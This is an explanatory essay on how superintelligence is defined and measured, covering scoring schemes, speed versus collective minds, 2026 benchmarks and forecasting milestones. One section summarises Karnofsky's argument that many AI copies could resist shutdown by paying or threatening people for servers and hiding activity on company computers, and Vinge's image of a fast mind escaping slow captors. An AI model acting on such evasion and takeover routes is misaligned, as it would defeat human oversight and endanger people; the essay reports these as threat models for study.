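| Average, with each score capped at 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (the 100th root of all the scores multiplied together) | 0.54 | 2 |
| Domains passed, with a pass mark of 1 | 1 | 100 |

Only the plain average puts the lopsided system ahead. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) groups tasks into families and bases generality on the share of families a system passes, where passing means its average quality reaches a threshold. The overall index is a geometric mean of ten properties, including economic throughput, each capped at 1. If all ten had equal weight, raising throughput from 0.5 to 1 would raise the index by only 7 per cent.

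Counting passes also has weaknesses. With a pass mark of 1, a system that scores 0.99 in every domain passes none, while one that scores 1.01 passes all. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" requires a mark well above 1, but a system that scores between 2 and 3 in every domain would pass everything at a mark of 2 and nothing at a mark of 3. The count also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. If addition, subtraction and long division were separate domains, a calculator would pass all three.

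### The objection that people are specialists too

Writers who want AI to be general often point to people as proof that general intelligence exists. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that people are general. They argue that evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only compared with other people. Programs that play much better than he does are no longer particularly hard to write.

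Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis and Musk disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues less than they seem to, because Hassabis and Musk mean what a brain could do in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues mean what it can do in a lifetime. For example, a person with endless paper and patience could work through Deep Blue's program by hand, but would not live long enough to finish a game.

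Bostrom's definition works whether or not people are good at everything, because it compares machines with people as they are. The argument is a bigger problem for Legg and Hutter's score, which covers every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could do well across such a range. If they are right, a high score is impossible, but researchers can still use the scale to compare how general two systems are.

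Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This still requires great breadth, since "any task" is as wide as Bostrom's "virtually all domains", but the system only has to be able to learn the tasks and needn't have mastered them already.

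Speed of adaptation is different from throughput. The robot that sorted brackets for Mercedes-Benz needed a few weeks of extra training, so it would do badly on this measure however many brackets it sorted in an hour. But throughput can still affect the result, depending on how testers measure learning. Suppose a person learns a job from 20 examples in an eight-hour day, while a machine needs 10,000 examples and gets through them in a minute. The machine learns 480 times faster, but the person is 500 times more efficient in their use of examples. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both speed and efficiency, and a tester would have to say which one counts.

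Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialists to keep outperforming general systems, because a system that spreads its resources over many tasks has less for each. They say that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AI systems. AlphaFold is evidence for this view, as are the specialised robot models that still beat language models at opening doors. Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes software, is evidence against it because it did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could match specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Given that exception, their claim is mainly about how to build a broad system and gives little reason to drop breadth from the definition.

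### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and point out that there are many possible goals and environments, with no correct way to list or weigh them. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give it a very different score. They would therefore abandon the progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence.

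Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures that few people would share. The robot tests fit this description, since the model that played a toy piano perfectly could hardly load a dishwasher. They warn that a brilliant result on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability, and that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove a system lacks general intelligence, because people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions.

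The choice of domains is especially important for factories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that grasping an object with five fingers and making sense of a cluttered scene both require intelligence. Morris and colleagues make physical tasks optional. A system that beat everyone at every desk job but couldn't pick up a cup could therefore be a superintelligence on Morris and colleagues' grid, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would count that inability as a gap in its intelligence.

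Their objection is strongest for systems with mixed abilities. If a machine beats people in every domain on the list, it scores higher overall whatever positive weights the domains are given. If it wins in 60 domains and loses in 40, the result depends on the weights. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to be better in nearly every domain, so it depends much less on agreement about weights than a claim that some present-day model is "smarter than people". It still needs a list of domains, and "of interest" means of interest to us. Genewein and colleagues accept this limitation. They define both AGI and superintelligence relative to human performance, and they expect real systems to have uneven abilities.

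### How uneven the leading models are in late 2026

Even within a single field, the leading models are uneven. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether the people who maintain real software would accept a model's changes to it. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero. Some requirements are not in the instructions. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of a program, the model should also fix the same bug in a similar part.

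Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3. GPT-6 Astra had written the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in 17 hours, but it scored less than half the marks when it had to change existing software to a maintainer's satisfaction.

These scores compare the models with a demanding standard, not with people. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference answer differs from the change that the project accepted, so some of the programmers who wrote those changes might have lost marks too.

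One likely reason for the contrast is how fully each task is specified. A Lean statement contains everything a proof must satisfy. In another such case, reported in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November models formalised the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours during pre-release testing. Many coding tests are nearly as explicit. Cognition quotes one that requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times to an existing software library and lists features that can be left out. Real requests are much less explicit, and in Cognition's experience models still struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes.

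The FrontierCode results also show how much a ranking depends on the test. On the earlier FrontierCode 1.1, the model SWE-2 was 4.6 points behind Opus 5.5. On the new version it was 21.6 points behind, and it fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed for both versions. The new tasks require larger changes and more thoroughness, so "coding" covers several abilities, and a model that is good at one may be weaker at another. Any overall ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, which is the difficulty Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

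## Deciding whether speed and numbers alone can be enough

A machine could surpass people in virtually every domain without having any thought that a clever person couldn't have. It might think as people do but a million times faster, or run as a billion copies at once. Some writers would call such a machine superintelligent. Others think extra speed and copies can't make up for the lack of a better mind.

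### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom accepted both speed and numbers as forms of superintelligence. In his 2014 book he described a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". His main example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To it, a cup's half-second fall from a table would seem to last well over an hour. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

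A collective superintelligence consists of "a large number of smaller intellects" that together far outperform anything that exists today across many very general domains. Companies and academic fields already pool many minds on a smaller scale, and they do best at jobs that are easy to split into parts, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. To show what a much larger collective could do, Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive on MegaEarth at once.

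The third form, a quality superintelligence, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". In Bostrom's account, it could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals, such as chimpanzees, can't.

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, often sooner. Someone who thinks and reads ten times as fast will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group may have more varied knowledge, but a single fast mind could also try one approach after another.

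Bostrom argued that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. For example, a speed superintelligence could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better mind. The distinction would then matter less in the long run, but only if the fast mind is good enough at designing minds to succeed.

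MegaEarth is less persuasive as an example of what numbers alone can do. It has geniuses because people differ, so a huge population includes some very unusual people. A million copies of one average person would include no Einsteins, so with AI, the choice of which system to copy can matter more than the number of copies.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* also doubted that a larger population produces proportionally more great work. He pointed out that Europe produced Newton when it had fewer than 200 million people, and that there are far more trained composers today but not a thousand as good as Mozart. By his own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even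 notice most of what their colleagues publish.

Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and that a discovery like general relativity can be made only once. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments were simple enough for many laboratories. Within a few years, he said, a publishable result required stacking several flawless sheets with wires in exact positions. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Neither side had data to settle the matter, but under either explanation MegaEarth would advance much less than a million times as fast as we do.

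### Billions of human-level copies

Genewein and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to see how this would fall short of superintelligence. They accept that extra copies don't make any single copy more intelligent. Their main uncertainty is whether the supply of chips, energy and money can keep growing long enough. They cite an estimate that the number of AI systems in operation could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a million copies would become a billion in a little over two years.

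They also use this growth to answer the worry that research gets harder. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if the effective computing power for AI grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months.

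AI groups might also be easier to manage than human ones. The head of a large company can't talk to every employee, so information passes through layers of managers and loses detail on the way. An AI chief executive could talk to each employee individually, which would make many of those layers unnecessary.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at roughly beating 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year. A billion expert-level copies running at human speed would supply a billion person-years in a year, or 5,000 times as much. But if the project requires ten years of sequential steps, they would still take ten years. To finish within a year, the copies would also need to run at least ten times as fast as people, so a fast collective has a much better case for being superintelligent than one that is only large.

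A more serious difficulty is that Genewein and colleagues use "human-level" to mean roughly the level of the median adult, while a superintelligence has to beat experts. A billion typical adults would not outperform 20,000 physicists at physics without first learning the subject. A fast system could go through years of study in weeks, and the operator could then make a billion copies of the trained system. So the argument only works if the system can learn an expert's job, not just match the median adult's present skills.

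Genewein and colleagues also leave open which tasks a large group could do better than its members. Human organisations gain from having different specialists, but nobody yet knows how much near-identical copies can gain from being given different instructions. If groups help with only a narrow set of tasks, a billion copies will excel at those tasks but do no better than one copy at the rest.

### How numbers can be dangerous without a cleverer mind

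Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He starts with a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer would already own enough hardware for an enormous number of copies:

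copies that can run for a year = computing used in training / computing that one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky estimates that the computing used to train an AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, until there were billions of them.

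Karnofsky thinks a large, coordinated population of AIs would find ways to keep running if people tried to switch off its servers. It could get people to rent servers for it by paying or threatening them, or hide its activities on a company's computers while appearing to do the company's work. He compares the AIs to a huge number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about them even if none was a genius.

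Karnofsky leaves aside whether AI systems would want to do this, and he assumes that they would cooperate. If the copies were loyal to rival owners, their total number would matter much less. The argument is also about power, which is not the same as intelligence. An army of ordinary soldiers can defeat a brilliant general who has no troops. But a population that could out-plan, out-trade and out-invent all of humanity combined would exceed human performance in a great many domains, and would come close to Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

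Cyberattacks already show, on a much smaller scale, how speed and numbers can do harm without new ideas. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a sharp rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency judged that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and that their software could do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people without these tools, and they learned from failures immediately. They were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

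The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point earlier that month. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he attributed the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find at an unprecedented scale. If a company has 10,000 systems online and has left a password exposed on one of them, a person who checks 100 systems a day would need about 50 days on average to find it. A thousand agents that each check one system a minute would check all of them in ten minutes.

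Attackers benefit so much from scale because the work can be divided perfectly among many agents and it is easy to check whether a password works. Once the company has removed the password, more agents of the same kind will find nothing. The agency says that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The finding is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents can cause serious harm, but the attacker it describes does familiar things very quickly and is far from superintelligent.

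It also describes only one autumn's attacks, and the strongest models may be capable of much more. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for all organisations.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had separated speed from quality two decades before Bostrom's book. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than a faster version of ours. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours, but its thoughts would presumably still be about food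 and smells.

Vinge worried even about weak superhumanity, meaning a human-like mind that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape, which would feel like about five minutes to the captors. Vinge thought the prisoner would almost certainly get out. So the dog example doesn't show that a fast human-like mind would be harmless or easy to control.

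The example shows that speed multiplies only the abilities a mind already has. *A Definition of AGI* builds a similar idea into its scoring, where speed contributes at most 10 points out of 100. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57 in total, including 3 points for speed. Perfect marks on every speed test would have raised its total only to 64. Greater speed would also not have changed its score of zero for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning from new experience.

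The paper compares a mind to an engine whose performance is limited by its weakest parts. A system with a total score of 90 could still be badly impaired if it scored zero for storing memories, because it would have to relearn its situation at the start of every task. The figures for GPT-5 are out of date, but the reasoning applies to newer systems too. But a full score represents the ability of one well-educated adult, so it doesn't measure what a million such adults, or one running a million times as fast, could achieve.

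Those who favour speed can reply that human thinking, unlike a dog's, accumulates, because we write down what we learn and the next person starts from there. Genewein and colleagues observe that in recent human history, culture has increased what people can do much more than genetic change has. Specialisation has also helped. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt all day, even with every relevant textbook. A community of human-like minds given a thousand extra years would be able to keep building on its own discoveries throughout that time.

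A lone human mind might gain less from speed. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He expected a weakly superhuman machine to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 50,000 years, so the machine could do a great deal before it burned out. An operator could also restart it from an earlier copy and give that copy the first one's notes.

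Today's AI systems may still share one of the dog's limits. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that models trained mainly on human writing can recombine our concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with no science from Newton's time or later. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. If the hypothesis is right, a billion fast copies might spend a thousand years only recombining ideas that people already had.

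Even that could be enormously productive, as the mathematics of 2026 shows. Genewein and colleagues also think large groups might go far beyond human level despite such a limit on each member. But a group that had to find new concepts by studying the physical world would need to run experiments, and faster thinking does little to speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of an organism.

### Why a corporation is not a superintelligence

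In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped create, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that pooling ordinary minds does not make a large company a superintelligence. He accepted that companies far outperform individuals at work that divides well, as when Boeing designs a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he argued that even a company as large as Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at Go in 2010. It could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it probably could not have played much better than that.

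Yudkowsky's other example is a real chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. They had a day for each move and advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. The team's discussions were public, so he could follow its plans, but a team that large should have overcome that disadvantage if the number of players were what mattered in chess.

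Organisations are also slow compared with their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can react immediately, but only with one person's intelligence. The company as a whole may be much better than any employee at designing procedures against theft, but doing so takes months or years.

These examples are a much bigger problem for the collective form than for the speed form. A chess player who thought a thousand times as fast as Kasparov would have almost three years of thinking time for each of Kasparov's days, and could spend some of it learning to play better. AI collectives could also avoid some of the weaknesses of companies. Their members can exchange information much faster than people can and, unlike Boeing, an operator who finds one excellent AI engineer can make ten thousand copies of it.

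Bostrom's definition already excludes existing companies, because a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every present-day cognitive system. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't refute Bostrom, but it makes it less likely that simply enlarging an organisation would be enough. Companies are limited at Go and chess because the work can't be divided among many people, and a company ten times as large would face the same limit.

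### Whether minds differ only in speed and memory

On one view, there is no such thing as a qualitatively better mind, and what people call superintelligence is ordinary intelligence with better equipment. The usual evidence for machine superiority is faster processing, larger memory, perfect copying and instant sharing of knowledge. None of these is a new way of thinking, just as a crane that lifts far more than a person can is still only lifting. On this view, the danger comes from familiar faults, such as pursuing a badly chosen goal, in systems that act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to intervene.

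This argument is a good reason not to treat every advantage as a sign of an incomprehensible mind, but it is weaker as proof that no better kind of thinking can exist. Our difficulty in imagining one doesn't show that it is impossible, since dogs can't imagine algebra. Better equipment, such as a larger memory, can also make as much practical difference as a new ability would. Someone who can hold a thousand facts in mind at once may notice a connection that a person who holds five would never see.

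The physicist David Deutsch gives a deeper reason to doubt that there are better kinds of mind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, so an old laptop differs from a supercomputer only in speed and storage. Deutsch thinks that minds able to create explanations likewise differ only in speed and memory.

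The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If we lacked something else, we could never grasp the explanations for some parts of the world, and he sees no good reason to believe that.

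Deutsch and Vinge would agree that a dog can't create explanations at any speed. They disagree about whether a mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. The proofs of 2026 fit Deutsch's view reasonably well, since mathematicians can follow them with enough effort, even where the AI was ahead of its human colleague. But the models that found these proofs had learned from human mathematics, so we would expect them to use ideas that people can understand. The proofs therefore provide little evidence about what a very different mind might produce.

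If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence is impossible, but speed and memory become more important because they are the only ways one such mind can surpass another. Being able to understand something in principle may also be of little use. No person could finish an argument that takes 10,000 years to read at human speed, but a mind that ran a million times as fast could read it in under four days. A defender of speed superintelligence could therefore accept Deutsch's argument and still expect people to be helpless against a fast enough machine.

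### What is being multiplied

Most of these disagreements arise because the writers imagine speeding up or copying different things. Bostrom starts with a human mind, Genewein and colleagues with a human-level AGI, and Karnofsky with a system that can do any remote worker's job. Each of these is already general and can learn new things. Vinge starts with a dog, which lacks that generality, so his example is not an objection to the others. It does apply to anyone who expects to get a superintelligence by speeding up or copying a narrow system.

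The systems in the earlier cases can be put to the same test:

| What is multiplied | What more copies would add | Is it general? |
|---|---|---|
| A music generator | More songs | No |
| A production line | More of the same products | No, although some of its robots can learn new jobs |
| AlphaFold | More predictions of protein shapes | No |
| A general agent such as Claude | More research, software, analysis and other work | Partly, with important gaps |

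A billion music generators would greatly increase the number of new songs, but none of them could negotiate a recording contract. A billion copies of AlphaFold, each with its own chip, could predict the shapes of 200 million medium-sized proteins in about a minute, but they couldn't decide which protein would make a good drug target. Running any of these systems faster has the same effect as copying it, because both produce more of the same kind of output.

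The production line is a slightly harder case because robots can be trained for new jobs. The robot that sorted brackets for Mercedes-Benz learned the job in a few weeks of extra training, and an engineer could train others for different jobs. A thousand robots, each with a different skill, would be much more versatile than a thousand bracket sorters, but they would still depend on someone to notice that a new skill was needed and arrange the training.

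A collection of narrow systems, with one for music, another for proteins and a million more for other tasks, might cover virtually every domain, but it would still need a general system to coordinate it. The coordinator would have to decide which systems a new problem needs, divide the work between them and recognise when none of them is suitable. Adding more music generators would not provide that ability. Genewein and colleagues take this kind of division of labour seriously as a route to superintelligence, but the specialists they have in mind are general systems.

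The general agents of 2026 come much closer to meeting the premise. The same model can write software, search a protein database and help to prove a famous theorem, and it can use narrow systems such as AlphaFold as tools. But Genewein and colleagues still describe current models as superhuman in many respects and "not yet general enough". The most important gaps are in skills that a human worker could learn on the job. A new employee who fails at a task on Monday is usually better at it by Friday. An agent can keep notes, but its underlying model normally stays the same until its developer trains it again, so an extra year of running time may improve an agent less than a year of experience improves a person.

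A billion copies of such an agent would probably outperform any human organisation at work that is easy to divide and check. They would not yet meet Bostrom's definition, because no number of copies could do a task that every copy fails at and none can break into easier parts. The copies might overcome these limits by doing AI research and building a better successor, as Bostrom's idea of indirect reach suggests. Speed and numbers would then have helped to create a superintelligence, but the successor would be superintelligent partly because it was a better system than the original agent.

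## Writing a forecast that says which kind of superhuman it means

In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is only a bundle of tasks.

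Both dates now look too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, though by less than superforecasters and the public. Even so, if changing one noun can move a forecast by 69 years, readers need to know the exact wording before they compare dates.

### What the best-known milestones require

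The survey's wording includes cost, so a machine that did every job better than people but cost ten times as much would not qualify.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose other advantages, speed and number of copies, to define the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027, the scenario it published in 2025. The system must be able to do any coding task in AI research that the AI company's best engineer can do. Using 5 per cent of its computing power, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. For a company with 1,000 research engineers, that means 30,000 copies doing the work of 900,000 people.

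The group's newer milestones describe a choice an employer would make. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say an "Automated Coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its coding AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a similar test for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR), which is roughly that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

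Neither definition mentions speed or the number of copies, but these can still matter. An employer choosing between two workforces cares about total output, so a million fast, fairly good AI researchers might be worth more than a hundred brilliant people, at least on work that can easily be divided among them.

The same update includes a second milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which must be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This tests quality and breadth, so running more copies of an AI helps it qualify only where the copies improve its answers.

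*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats TED-AI as superintelligence. But a TED-AI that narrowly beat every expert would not meet Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence "greatly" exceed people. It might also lose to the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in DeepMind's definition.

OpenAI's milestones are more modest. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

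| Milestone | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, in the researchers' survey | Quality, low cost and breadth | 50% by 2047, as forecast in 2023 |
| Superhuman coder | Quality, speed, copies and low cost, in coding | March 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario |
| OpenAI's research intern | Quality on well-defined research tasks | Reached by September 2026, according to OpenAI |
| SAR | A more valuable workforce for AI research | Likely in 2027 |
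| TED-AI | Quality and breadth | 35–65% before 2028 |

### What the 2027 dates rest on

The last two dates are from Lifland and colleagues' November update, and the SAR date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both dates are much earlier than the group's previous forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), group member Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder, an easier milestone than SAR, was mid-2028 in April. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

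The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

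They then estimated SAR's date in several ways. Their model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure. They got mid-2028 by extending the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Outsiders can't fully check the starting point, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli objects that this evidence concerns only one of the two milestones. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, and a system that excels at AI research may still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. METR's report moved him strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting progress to then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A forecaster could therefore consistently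 think SAR likely in 2027 and TED-AI unlikely.

Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

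The answers were hypothetical, and Anthropic's models may help its staff more than OpenAI's help theirs. But OpenAI's question resembles the SAR test, with answers on a scale, and 40 per cent of a team is far from all of it. If companies asked this question every few months, forecasters could track progress towards the milestone.

### Whether superhuman AI has already arrived

Some people think the event being forecast has already happened. The economist Noah Smith writes in his newsletter Noahpinion that AGI or ASI (artificial superintelligence), "or whatever you want to call it, is certainly here". He points to AI's mathematical results, such as its disproof of the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and to its rapid improvement in every kind of mental work. He concedes that people are still better at some mental tasks, but says those advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies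 them.

Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence arrived and "turned out to be kind of incremental". Sosin suggests talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. An hour of conversation can test breadth of knowledge and quick reasoning, but it can't show whether the model would run a two-year project better than those friends.

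The specialists Musser interviewed in September for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* had other tests in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped found AGI research, says today's models are not yet general, because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text. The two could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI, because only Bach's definition includes efficient learning.

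Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, found that OpenAI's Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If he is right, Astra gives him a speed advantage, which Smith would also accept. But whether Astra has a creative spark is partly a question of fact, and the best evidence came after Goertzel's remark, in November, when Alpöge described Claude as far ahead of him on parts of the Riemann proof.

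Another real disagreement is about how much better than people a mind can be. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Smith thinks this may be true of individual minds, but still expects huge economic gains because operators can copy AI systems and connect them to vast amounts of data. Someone who accepts both claims could say that superintelligence is impossible or that it is already here, depending on whether the word covers scale.

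Many sceptics don't deny that AI is heading towards superhuman ability. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the strongest sceptical arguments concern only how fast and how far AI will progress. Better definitions won't settle that disagreement, but they can turn it into questions about whether AI will have a particular ability by a particular date.

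### Naam's challenge to the task-length forecasts

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares two estimates of this length. For the first, he converts models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into METR-style task lengths. The second comes from the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to agents.

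He uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the length measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the length measured inside Google. The original AI 2027 scenario's figures are 111 and 114 times those internal measurements. For the leading models on 1 September, benchmarks imply 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

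The OpenAI data come from the company's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would need, which is shown in the first two rows below. The other two rows are a rough calculation from those shares.

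| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The calculation uses odds. If *p* is the chance of success, then

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

In October the odds were 0.85 for tasks of about 2.8 hours (the geometric midpoint of the first group) and 0.54 for tasks twice as long, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4. If the same pattern holds for short tasks, reaching those odds means halving the length about 3.4 times, to about 16 minutes.

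This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but the rate of progress depends on the success rate chosen. At 50 per cent, the length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than the doubling every three to four months on METR's tests since 2024. At 80 per cent it hardly grew, though the 80 per cent figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the two groups that OpenAI measured.

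OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. If they hand over harder jobs as the models improve, the success rates will understate the improvement. Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents managed 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as a 75 per cent failure rate, but OpenAI counted only the jobs that needed no human intervention. Some of the others may have succeeded with help, as more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks did in the company's September report.

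#### How far the replies answer him

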